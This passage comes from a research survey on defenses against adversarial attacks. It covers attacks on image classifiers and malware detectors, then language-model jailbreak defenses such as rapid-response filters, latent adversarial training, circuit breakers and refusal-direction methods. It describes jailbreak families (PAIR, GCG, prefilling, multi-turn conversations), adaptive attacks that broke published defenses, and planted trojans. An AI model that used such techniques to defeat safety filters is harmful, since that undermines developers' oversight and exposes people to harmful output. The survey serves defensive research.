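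The method still relies on an unstated assumption that the attacker's changes are faint, because the added noise must be strong enough to hide the attack but weak enough to leave the subject recognizable. A large colored polygon or a bank of fog would probably remain as recognizable as the subject, and the diffusion model may treat it as part of the scene.

Purification is also hard to evaluate, because an adaptive attack has to follow gradients back through many denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and the random noise makes each gradient unreliable. The original evaluation approximated these gradients. In 2023, Mintong Kang, Dawn Song and Bo Li published DiffAttack, which computes them more accurately, one small segment at a time. It lowered the measured accuracy of diffusion-based purification under L-infinity attacks by more than 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and more than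 10 on ImageNet. Purification still gave some protection, but much of its apparent lead over adversarial training had come from testing it with weak attacks.

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a 2024 defense by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, fared worse. It gives a network several copies of the picture at different resolutions, with small random changes, and collects predictions from the middle layers as well as the last one. A voting rule then limits the influence of any single overconfident prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reasoned that an attack designed to fool the final layer often leaves the earlier layers correct, and that a change that works at one resolution may fail at another. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training.

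Later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues found that the random changes and the voting rule had made the gradients nearly useless to AutoAttack. They adapted the attack by averaging over the randomness and using a smoother voting rule while searching for adversarial images. Accuracy fell from 48% to below 15% on CIFAR-100, and also dropped sharply on CIFAR-10. No one had yet tested the defense on a new type of attack, and it failed against one with the same L-infinity limit as the original evaluation.

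## Updating a defense after a new attack appears

No training method described so far protects a classifier against every attack, so a defender may have to accept that some new attacks will succeed at first and try to repair the model before those attacks do much damage. How long an attack keeps working then matters as well as how often it succeeds.

### Two tolerances and a grace period

Dai and colleagues argued in 2024 for updating defenses after new attacks appear. Researchers usually treat robustness as a game with one round, in which the defender trains a model, the attacker attacks it, and the defender loses if the error is too high. Dai and colleagues objected that a real company has to keep its system running afterward. For example, a social media site can't foresee every way of disguising a banned post, but it can update its defense so that one disguise doesn't keep working for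 months. They made similar arguments about face recognition, image watermarks and jailbreaks.

They called the property they wanted adversarial resilience, and they also defined a simpler form of it, continual adaptive robustness. Let K(t) be the set of attacks the defender knows at time t, and let L(t) be the current model's expected loss when the attacker can use the worst attack in K(t) for each input. In the version of continual adaptive robustness that Dai and colleagues used in 2025, a defense meets the definition if, at every time t,

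$$L(t)\le\begin{cases}\delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{if the defender learned of an attack less than } \Delta t \text{ ago}\\ \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where δ_known is smaller than δ_unknown, and Δt is the grace period. Suppose a company tolerates 30% error normally and 60% for one day after it learns of a new attack. If an attack raises the error to 55% and an update brings it back to 30% by the next day, the defense meets the definition. If the attack raises the error to 98%, the defense fails at once, however quick the repair. The definition therefore still requires some resistance to attacks the defender hasn't seen.

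Two simple strategies show why both tolerances and the grace period are needed. Retraining from scratch on all known attacks whenever a new one appears may give a low error, but it requires a long grace period. If the defender instead trains one broadly robust model and never changes it, no grace period is needed, but the defender has to tolerate a high error permanently.

The grace period starts when the defender learns of the attack, which may be long after an attacker first uses it. The 2024 version separately requires the error to stay below the looser tolerance before then, but doesn't limit how long this earlier period can last. A short grace period therefore guarantees a quick repair once the defender knows of the attack, but the total exposure can still be long.

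The definition also assumes that the defender learns exactly how the attack works and can apply it to labeled training pictures. This is realistic if a research group publishes the attack or the company's own security team finds it. A defender who sees only the altered inputs sent to the deployed model has the harder task of achieving full adversarial resilience. Those inputs come without correct labels or unaltered originals, and there may be only a few of them. An attacker who knows the defender learns from these inputs can also send misleading ones to damage the model, which is called poisoning.

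### Four attacks in sequence

Dai and colleagues tested the easier version on CIFAR-10. Their procedure, continual robust training, starts with 100 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, then fine-tunes the model for 10 epochs each time the defender learns of a new attack. They trained the model against L2 attacks first, then introduced StAdv, L-infinity and ReColor in that order.

Training only on the newest attack is the quickest update to set up. The table gives the model's accuracy (%) after each stage of training.

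| Latest training attack | L2 | StAdv | L-infinity | ReColor | Union of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 1.24 |
| StAdv | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 5.87 |
| L-infinity | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.74 |
| ReColor | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 |

Each update works against the new attack, but the model loses robustness to earlier ones. Training on StAdv lowers accuracy under L2 attacks by 24 points, and the two later updates remove nearly all the protection against StAdv. After three updates, an attacker who can choose among the four attacks does almost as well as at the start. The difficulty of resisting several attacks at once explains only part of this loss. A network trained from scratch on both L2 and StAdv reached 58.65% accuracy under L2 and 57.21% under StAdv, so one network can resist both better than the fine-tuned model did.

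The logit penalty, which had already helped in initial training, also reduced the forgetting. When Dai and colleagues used it in both stages, fine-tuning on StAdv lowered L2 accuracy only from 69.84% to 62.22%. Part of the benefit came from initial training, because the penalized model already had 48.23% accuracy under StAdv before fine-tuning and needed to change less. To isolate the penalty's effect in fine-tuning, they also applied it only at that stage, for 144 pairs of old and new attacks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It usually raised union accuracy over the pair, by as much as 8.66 points. The random-noise penalty, which needs less compute and had worked well in initial training, often lowered union accuracy when used in fine-tuning.

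The penalty slows forgetting but does not stop it. By the end of the sequence, the penalized model that trained only on the newest attack had 25.77% accuracy under StAdv and a union accuracy of 19.2%. Replay, which means continuing to train on the old attacks alongside the new one, works better. It is easier here than in many other kinds of continual learning, because a defender who knows how to generate an attack can always generate it again. For replay, Dai and colleagues used a method that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2022. It picks one known attack for each batch of pictures, favoring attacks that the model handles badly.

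With this kind of replay and the penalty, the final model had a union accuracy of 34.92%. The initial training and three updates took 26.86 hours in total. Training a new model from scratch on all four attacks, using the worst one for each picture, gave 37.44% but took 61.09 hours. A defender who already had the earlier model when ReColor appeared would need only the last update, which took 3.35 hours.

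The penalty accounts for less of this result than the comparison suggests. Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned a model without the penalty, using the worst known attack for each picture. Its union accuracy was slightly higher, at 36.02%, and its stages took 26.75 hours in total. The penalized model was more accurate on unaltered pictures (87.62% against 83.64%) and quicker to update. Updating the unpenalized model requires running every known attack on every picture to find the worst one, so updates get slower as attacks are added, and the last one took 8.45 hours.

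An update can also weaken a model against the next attack. Before any update, the penalized model had 34.00% accuracy under L-infinity noise, which it had not yet trained on. After the StAdv update with replay, this accuracy fell to 15.36%, and union accuracy over all four attacks fell from 31.27% to 15.29%. A defender who tested only the known attacks would have missed these drops and considered the update successful.

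Dai and colleagues did not set values for the tolerances or the grace period, so the experiment can't show whether any defense met the definition. Even the best final model misclassified more than 60% of pictures when the attacker could choose among four attacks used in the model's training. A company would have to accept that error rate as normal.

### Where training from scratch did better

Training from scratch had a clearer advantage on other datasets. Dai and colleagues also tried a second sequence, L-infinity followed by StAdv, ReColor and L2. The table gives union accuracy (%) over the four attacks at the end of each sequence, with 10 epochs per update.

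| Dataset and first attack | Replay with penalty | Worst known attack, no penalty | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 34.92 | 36.02 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 38.24 | 41.48 | 37.44 |
| ImageNette, L2 | 42.62 | 41.40 | 55.31 |
| ImageNette, L-infinity | 51.95 | 54.19 | 55.31 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 8.11 | 14.55 | 18.74 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 15.96 | 18.61 | 19.15 |

Training from scratch did best in every case except CIFAR-10 with L-infinity as the first attack. On CIFAR-100 the penalty seems to have hurt, since replay reached 10.57% without it and 8.11% with it in the first sequence. Dai and colleagues thought that resisting several attacks was very hard on this dataset, where even models trained on an attack resist it poorly.

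Both kinds of updating did better on all three datasets when the sequence started with L-infinity. The sequences also differ in the order of the later attacks, so the first attack may not fully explain the improvement. But a defender can choose which attack to train on first, and that choice could matter more than the penalty.

Updating is still faster than training from scratch. On CIFAR-100, the last update with replay and the penalty took less than four hours, while training from scratch took 101. A defender could use both, deploying the quick update at once and replacing it when a model trained from scratch is ready. During the days in between, an attacker would face the less accurate updated model.

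### Malware that changes every month

Malware detection was one of the examples on the 2021 list. Makers of malware detectors already update their models regularly because new malware appears all the time. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested whether a detector that adapts to drift, the gradual change in malware over time, can also resist programs deliberately altered to evade it.

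Li and colleagues studied AdvDA, a detector that converts a Windows program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18. It trains on an older, fully labeled collection and 500 labeled programs from the current month. A second network is trained to predict from the detector's internal features whether a program is old or new, and the detector learns features that make this difficult, so what it learned from older malware carries over more easily to newer malware. Li and colleagues updated the detector each month from July to November 2024 and tested it on the following month's malware. Between 35% and 50% of the malware families in each test month had not appeared in the month before.

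They used two very different attacks:

- PGD has full access to the detector and makes small changes across the whole image, with an L-infinity limit of 2/255 or 8/255. The altered image need not correspond to a program that runs.
- MalGuise alters the program itself while preserving what it does. It sees only the detector's score, which it uses to choose between possible changes.

Monthly updating gave no protection against PGD, which succeeded every time against the ordinary detector. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the detector on examples of one attack or the other. The attack columns in the table give success rates, and all percentages are averages over the five test months and three false alarm rates, from 0.5% to 2%.

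| Extra training | PGD at 8/255 (%) | MalGuise (%) | Unaltered malware detected (%) | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 | 0.24 |
| PGD at 2/255, old and new programs | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 | 0.90 |
| PGD at 8/255, old and new programs | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 18.40 |

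Training on one attack gave no reliable protection against the other. Detectors trained on MalGuise examples still failed against PGD every time. MalGuise succeeded against the six PGD-trained detectors at rates from 10.2% to 15.0%, compared with 12.9% against the ordinary detector, and these differences are small relative to the variation between months. Li and colleagues attributed the lack of protection to PGD altering every pixel slightly while MalGuise alters a few places a lot.

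Protection also depended on the strength of the attack. The detector trained on PGD at 2/255 missed only 3.2% of malware attacked at that limit, but 75.9% at 8/255. Training at the larger limit fixed most of this, but lowered the detection of unaltered malware by about 13 points.

The MalGuise results are the more realistic of the two, but they may understate the attack's success rates across all detected malware. To compare the detectors fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine detectors caught beforehand. These programs, just 54 in one case, were the easiest to detect. The attack's 12.9% success rate against the ordinary detector seems largely due to that detector's design. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads a program's raw bytes. An ImageNet-pretrained network that relies on broad patterns in an image may be insensitive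 to small local changes.

When Li and colleagues altered only the new malware, updating the defense against MalGuise took about 46 minutes and hardly affected ordinary detection. In a real response, labeling the 500 new programs would probably take longer, because experts have to take them apart or observe them running in isolation. The defender also needs a working copy of the attack to generate training examples, and malware authors have no reason to provide one.

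Earlier results on training against known attacks were more favorable. In 2023 and 2024, Keane Lucas and colleagues showed that adversarial training helps malware detectors resist several attacks that alter a program's bytes. Attackers then began altering a program's control flow, the order in which its instructions run, as MalGuise does. Li and colleagues suggested combining detectors trained on different attacks and raising an alarm if any of them does. They haven't tested this, and it would probably increase false alarms. It would also cover only attacks that someone has already trained a detector to catch.

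### Learning from a single jailbreak

Developers of language models may have only a few examples of a new attack and no program that generates more. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well a filter can learn from such examples. The filter is a separate model that reads each request and blocks suspected jailbreaks before the main model answers. Companies already used similar filters. Their best method has four steps.

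1. Monitoring finds a successful jailbreak after the main model has answered it.
2. A language model writes many similar jailbreaks aimed at other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak.
3. The developer fine-tunes the filter on the original, the imitations and ordinary user requests.
4. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as many requests as before.

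Peng and colleagues called the second step jailbreak proliferation. Unlike most automated red teaming, it searches for close variants of a known attack rather than new attacks.

Tests of the method covered three language models and six types of jailbreak, including encoded requests and conversations that escalate over several turns. The tests also included a variant of each type that the defender had not seen, to imitate an attacker who modifies a jailbreak after the filter has changed. After the filter learned from one example of each type, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for jailbreaks of the observed types and by 93.6% for the unseen variants. The rates fell further as the defender saw more examples.

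Much of this effect came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues trained the filter only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, the attacks' average success rate over both test sets was 12%. With the full set of imitations, it was about 1.3%. The success rate was also about 40% lower when the strongest language model wrote the imitations than when the weakest did, though it did not fall steadily as the models got stronger.

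Other ways of using the same examples generalized less well. One method had a language model write text patterns to filter out the known jailbreaks. After one example of each type, the patterns reduced the success rate of the observed types more than fifteenfold, but they were much less effective against the variants.

After fine-tuning, the filter refused only slightly more ordinary requests. It may refuse more of those that come from other sources, because Peng and colleagues trained and tested it on ordinary requests from the same collection. They acknowledged that part of the result came from the filter adapting to that collection.

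These 2024 results come from models such as GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Because the variants are modifications of jailbreaks the defender had already seen, the study is good evidence that a defender can block a family of attacks after seeing one member. It doesn't measure resistance to an entirely new family. Peng and colleagues left open whether attackers who know how the filter learns could design jailbreaks around it.

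### Harm before the first detection

The main objection to all these methods is that an attack may cause harm before anyone notices it. Suppose a developer takes ten days to discover a jailbreak and one day to update the filter. Halving the update time shortens the exposure only from 11 days to 10.5. If a single answer can cause serious harm, even an instant update after the first detection comes too late.

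Peng and colleagues accepted this for cases where one answer can directly cause substantial harm, and said that rapid response alone may be inadequate in those cases. But they argued that many cases are different. Some misuse requires a long series of exchanges with the model, which gives the developer time to interrupt it. Attackers may also reveal a jailbreak by trying it on minor requests before using it for something dangerous. The first person to find a jailbreak may mean no harm, and developers can offer rewards, known as bug bounties, to encourage such people to report what they find.

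The reply is convincing for harms that build up gradually, such as spam or harassment, if monitoring works. Peng and colleagues assumed that it does, since their benchmark gives the defender successful jailbreaks to learn from. Dai and colleagues left detecting unknown attacks to future work. Neither study measured how long an attack would go unnoticed, which could matter more than the hours spent retraining. For instance, if a malware author tests programs on a private copy of a detector, the detector's maker has nothing to observe until the malware is in use.

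When a single successful attack is enough to cause harm, even the looser tolerance in the definition of continual adaptive robustness has to be strict from the start. A developer then needs a model that already resists most new attacks, and can use rapid updates to limit how often the rest succeed.

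## Training language models to resist attacks they have not seen

Designers of image defenses can limit how far an attacker's altered picture may be from the original, but text has no agreed measure of distance. Changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, while a translation changes every word and keeps the meaning. Success is also defined differently, since a jailbreak must get the model to give harmful help, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to produce a wrong label.

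Attack types differ in language, format, length or number of turns, and it matters which of these a test held out of training. Papers use the word "unseen" both for new instances of a known type and for new types. If a developer trains a model to resist nonsense strings produced by one search program, new strings from that program are new instances of a known type, while a persuasive conversation is a new type.

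Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The share it refuses is called over-refusal, and it is the counterpart of lost accuracy on unaltered pictures. XSTest, a common test, uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about shooting in soccer. A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, so a low attack success rate means little without a measure of over-refusal.

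### Abilities that safety training did not reach

The usual explanation for why new types of jailbreak work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Developers first pretrain a model on a huge and varied collection of text, then teach it to refuse harmful requests using a much narrower set of examples. Pretraining may teach the model to follow requests in formats or encodings that never appear in the safety training, so it has not learned to refuse them. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalization and distinguished it from competing objectives, where a request sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse.

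They used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the best models. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 taken or adapted from the developers' own red teaming. The models had been trained on requests like these 32, so the failures came from the form of the requests rather than an unfamiliar topic. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, even if inaccurate.

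Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem, because a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to miss. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) notes that the latest models resist nonsense strings better, but that attacks spread over several turns remain hard to detect because each turn looks harmless.

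No developer can list every ability a model has picked up. Several defenses therefore train on something other than the wording of the attack.

### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of its input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into an early part f and a later part g, and trained it to solve

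$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

PGD adds δ to the output of f, rather than to the input x as in ordinary adversarial training, and the model learns to answer correctly anyway. If many different inputs cause a failure through similar internal states, a search among those states could find the failure without finding any of the inputs. But some states within the limit can't arise from any real input, and training on them may be wasted effort.

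Casper and colleagues tested this first on images. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for one pass through the data, then tested it against 18 held-out attacks from the ImageNet-UA collection. Latent training produced all the best combinations of accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack. On a measure combining the two, its improvement was 68% larger than that of ordinary adversarial training. They chose which layer to attack by comparing results for several layers, so the held-out attacks may have influenced the choice.

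In the same experiment, ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the model more vulnerable to the 18 attacks. Kang and colleagues had found that such training helps against similar attacks, and a few versions did improve. A short round of fine-tuning may work less well than adversarial training from the start.

Gains on text were smaller. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent training beat adversarial training by about 1% on attacks written by people. Casper and colleagues also planted trojans, which are hidden responses set off by particular triggers, in Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. They then trained it further on desirable text without the triggers. Latent training removed the trojans better on one dataset, and adversarial training did so on the other. In some runs both methods strengthened the trojans, as did adding random noise to the activations.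 A developer who didn't know about the trojans would have had no sign of this. The study did not test jailbreaks.

### Aiming at harmful answers

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a targeted version of the method against jailbreaks. This version searches for a change in activations that makes the model give a specific harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite the change. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite requests, prefilling supplies the start of the answer, and AutoPrompt and GCG use gradients to search for strings of text.

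| Test | Original model (%) | Refusal training (%) | With adversarial training on embeddings and activations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Very long input combined with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

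The training data contained plain harmful requests but none of the five jailbreak types, so this is a fair test of whether the defense works on new types. Refusal training alone made PAIR more successful, while the full method reduced the success rate of every attack. The full method also attacks embeddings, the numbers that represent the input text, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of attacking deeper layers. All the attacks already existed, and none was designed to defeat this defense. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand.

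Latent adversarial training may make a model refuse far more harmless requests than the last row suggests. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compared several defenses against six jailbreaks. On Llama-2-7B, latent adversarial training cut the average attack success rate from 14.2% to 1.3%, but the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered fell from 72% to 10%. The Llama-2-7B that Sheshadri and colleagues trained still answered 96.2% of harmless requests. Part of the gap could be due to the requests they used, which GPT-4 wrote to resemble the harmful ones in style and which may have been easier to recognize as harmless than those in XSTest. Even so, a model that refuses nine in ten XSTest requests is hard to deploy.

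Another criticism is that the training isn't varied enough. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier versions of latent training find only one change in activations at each step, so the model repeatedly practices refusing the same sort of harmful behavior. Real jailbreaks lead to many sorts of harmful behavior, including role-play, code and answers in other languages.

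Chen and colleagues search for several changes at once and score them together by how far they shift a deeper layer. The score is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of a matrix whose columns are the average shifts. Two shifts of length 1 score 2 if they are at right angles and about 1.41 if they are identical, so the search favors changes with different effects. On three open models, they report more varied harmful behavior during training and better resistance to jailbreaks afterward, without excessive refusals.

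The internal effects of latent training also need monitoring. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that latent training concentrated refusal in fewer internal directions, which helped in some tests with access to the model's internals and hurt in others.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers start from the harmful answer instead of the attack. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that different jailbreaks must eventually produce similar harmful text, so disrupting the activations behind that text should stop them all. For harmful examples, the training loss is

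$$L_{\text{harm}}=\max\bigl(0,\;\cos(h_{\text{new}},h_{\text{old}})\bigr),$$

where h_old is the original model's activations and h_new those of the model in training. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pushes it toward zero, so the model can no longer continue the harmful text coherently. A second loss keeps activations on ordinary conversations close to their original values. Many of the harmful examples consist of an answer with its request removed, which lets the model practice on harmful text that its usual refusal would otherwise have prevented.

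Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, measured over direct requests and nine types of attack, from 38.1% to 3.8%. The rate for prefilling fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, and the rate for PAIR fell from 18.7% to 7.5%. The approach also looked promising on Mistral-7B, where it resisted PAIR better than adversarial training did. Against a version adversarially trained on GCG with HarmBench's method, GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time and PAIR 59.9%. With circuit breakers, which did not train on either attack, these rates were 11.2% and 23.3%.

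Llama-3-8B also refused 6.2% of harmless requests from a collection of real conversations, up from 2.2%. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, robustness on other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training category. The method seems to need less knowledge of the attack than adversarial training does, but it still needs examples of the harm.

Later tests found several weaknesses. Zou and colleagues had reported a 9.6% success rate for an attack that changes the input embeddings directly. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) raised it to 100% with a few simple changes to the attack. The original figure clearly overstated the protection, although the attack matters less for a model that users can reach only through a chat window, because it requires access to the model's internals.

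It is also unclear how much the training affects answer quality. The publicly released safety-trained Llama-3 model scored 0.76 points higher than the original on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of answer quality. Safety training usually lowers quality, so *AnchorRep* (2026) repeated the training from the official recipe and obtained a model that scored 0.18 points lower than the original. The cause of the difference is unknown. A loss of 0.18 is small, but the released model's score is a poor measure of how the recipe affects quality.

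### Attacks that unfold over a conversation

Among new types of attack, circuit breakers fail most clearly against multi-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with 20 automated conversations for each of ten harmful goals. Against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, 54.2% succeeded, only slightly fewer than against the original model. The 3.8% average for single-turn attacks was measured with different goals and a different judge, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automated judge's verdicts sometimes didn't match their own definition of success. These differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 3.8% and 54.2%.

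To look for a cause inside the model, they also trained a small classifier on the defended model's activations. It could separate harmful from harmless single-turn answers with 99.9% accuracy, but it labeled much of the harmful text from successful multi-turn attacks as harmless, and made this mistake more often as the conversation got longer. Removing the markers that separate the speakers' turns made almost no difference. The context built up during the conversation therefore seems to matter more than the number of turns, and single-turn training examples lack that context.

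People can exploit the same weakness. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested four defenses, including circuit breakers, by having expert red teamers talk to the protected models. The red teamers jailbroke the models much more often than six automated attacks did and produced 537 successful conversations.

Developers can train against such conversations once they know about them, but the model may then refuse more harmless requests. *X-Boundary* (2025) describes a method that separates harmful and harmless activations more precisely. On Llama-3-8B, it did as well as circuit breakers against one automated multi-turn attack, but the refusal rate on harmless requests was about 20 percentage points higher with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers can therefore keep that attack's success rate low, but with extra refusals that the original single-turn tests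 did not show.

### More than one way to refuse

Coalson and Hong offer an explanation for why some protection carries over between types of jailbreak. In many models, a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. All six jailbreaks they studied weakened the model's activity along this direction, by up to 83%, even though the jailbreaks had little text in common. Removing this direction was enough to disable refusal in all four models they examined, although models also contain other features related to refusal.

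Their defense builds in backups:

1. Find a direction that the current model needs in order to refuse.
2. Block it, along with every direction found earlier.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while these directions are blocked, and to answer harmless ones as the original model did.
4. Repeat, so that each round creates another way to refuse.

Averaged across five models, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time, and the models answered 88.5% of harmless requests. Coalson and Hong trained on 200 requests from XSTest and also used XSTest to measure over-refusal, so results might be worse on other borderline requests. An attack built to suppress all the directions at once would be a harder test than the six existing jailbreaks. A multi-turn attack would also be a harder test if it works by making the request look harmless instead of by suppressing refusal.

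### Reasoning about rules and spending more computation

A model may also resist new attacks better if it reasons about whether a request is allowed. In December 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules. Developers first give a model the relevant rules and have it answer requests, writing out its reasoning. A second model, also given the rules, selects the best examples. Developers then train the model on these examples without the rules in the input, so that it has to recall and apply them itself. Finally, they use reinforcement learning with a judge that has access to the rules.

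This could reduce mismatched generalization, because a model that understands a request in an unusual format can apply the rules to what the request means. Guan and colleagues reported better resistance to jailbreaks, fewer unnecessary refusals and better generalization beyond the training data. The combination is encouraging because most other defenses increase resistance but also cause extra refusals.

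Spending more computation on each answer can help a model resist an attack even without safety training for it. Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested this in January 2025 by letting the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, with no adversarial training for the tasks they studied. For many attacks, the success rate fell toward zero as the models used more computation. The exceptions included harmful requests where the rules were open to interpretation, since a model that reasons longer may still accept an attacker's misleading account of what is allowed. Some attacks targeted the reasoning itself, for example by getting the model to reason less.

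Independent work in 2025 confirmed part of this result. Tong Wu and colleagues showed that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust if the attacker couldn't see the reasoning, but less robust if the attacker could. Martin Kuo and colleagues designed an attack against safety reasoning and cut o1's refusal rate on their harmful requests from 98% to below 2%. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the attack shows that safety reasoning can itself become a target, which tests with older jailbreaks would not have revealed.

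### Training on one family and testing on others

Few of these studies vary which type of attack the model trains on while keeping everything else fixed. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, did. Their defense leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adjusts about 20% of its attention heads, the components that bring together information from different parts of a text. It multiplies the output of each selected head by

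$$\alpha=\exp\!\left[\log 5\cdot\tanh\!\left(\frac{q^{\top}w}{\sqrt{d}}+b\right)\right].$$

Here q is a list of d numbers that the head computes from the text at that point, and w and b are learned. The multiplier lies between 1/5 and 5, so the defense can weaken or strengthen a head but can't switch it off. Training determines the heads and the multipliers together. The adjustment applies only while the model reads the request, so it adds little to the response time.

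Obidov and colleagues used training sets of just 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. The harmful examples in each set were plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, GCG attacks, or a mixture of all three. The researchers then tested five models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on 235 new requests from each of nine families. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Harmful training examples | Harmful requests rejected (%) | Ordinary requests answered (%) | XSTest requests refused (%) |
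|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 71.21 | 99.08 | 8.64 |
| Plain requests only | 96.44 | 98.52 | 10.32 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32 | 97.00 | 11.12 |
| GCG only | 97.18 | 97.96 | 11.44 |
| All three | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |

After training on plain harmful requests alone, the models rejected an average of 96.44% of harmful requests across the nine families of test requests. These families include plain requests, but leaving those out lowers the average only to about 96.1%. Rejection of human-written jailbreaks rose from 57% to 94%, and rejection of PAIR attacks from 49% to 94%. Over-refusal rose by less than two percentage points, to 10.32%. Models given ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed training set rejected almost as many attacks, at 96.14%, but answered only about a quarter of ordinary requests. Most of them also fell to the level of guessing on a multiple-choice knowledge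 test, which makes them a weak baseline.

The design is clean, but six of the nine attack families use gradients or similar optimization to find strings of text, so similar attacks dominate the average. Obidov and colleagues also tuned the method's settings on examples from all three possible training families. Human-written jailbreaks and GCG were therefore not completely held out, even when training used only plain requests. PAIR was completely held out, and its results are the study's best evidence of protection against a different type of attack. PAIR also produced the weakest single result, with DeepSeek-7B rejecting 84.7% of attacks after training on plain requests.

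Obidov and colleagues then let two of the attacks search directly against the defended models. For models trained on plain requests, GCG's success rate rose from 4.4% to 11.1%, and PAIR's from 6.2% to 18.5%. The defense still helped, since the same attacks succeeded 30.5% and 51.1% of the time against undefended models. But these attacks only responded to the defended model's behavior, and neither was redesigned to exploit how AttentionSwitch works.

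Redesigning an attack around a defense can greatly increase how often the attack succeeds. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) examined a defense that detects jailbreaks from a model's activations. Standard GCG had a reported success rate of 0% against it, but an attack designed around its detection rule succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. Against a replacement that checks several layers, an attacker with full knowledge of the defense succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Zou and colleagues had also tested a detector based on activations, which did nearly as well as circuit breakers, but they acknowledged that their attackers didn't know about it.

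Attack success rates can also look too low if researchers check only one answer to each request. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a language model's most likely answer may be a refusal while other possible answers are harmful. A search guided by an estimate of how easily the model could produce harmful answers found jailbreaks that ordinary automated search missed, and running both searches found many more than either did alone.

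The AttentionSwitch tests also left out attacks that build up over a conversation, the type that defeated circuit breakers. AttentionSwitch's multipliers depend on the text the model is reading, and it is not yet known whether training them on 15 plain harmful requests is enough to detect a harmful goal spread over ten innocent-looking turns.

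## Whether automated red teaming changed the picture

The language-model defenses described so far mostly learned from a fixed collection of examples, in one case 15 harmful ones. Automated red teaming can keep producing new examples for as long as a developer pays for the computation. If the examples cover enough types of attack, a model trained on them might also resist types that nobody has used yet.

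### How the loop works

An automated red-teaming system consists of a generator that writes inputs, a target model, and a judge, which is usually another model or a program that checks for a specific outcome. One cycle works like this:

1. The developer gives the generator a goal, such as getting the target to reveal a private number.
2. The generator writes several inputs intended to achieve it.
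3. The target responds to each input.
4. The judge scores each response by whether, or how nearly, it achieved the goal.
5. The generator uses the scores to write better inputs in the next cycle.

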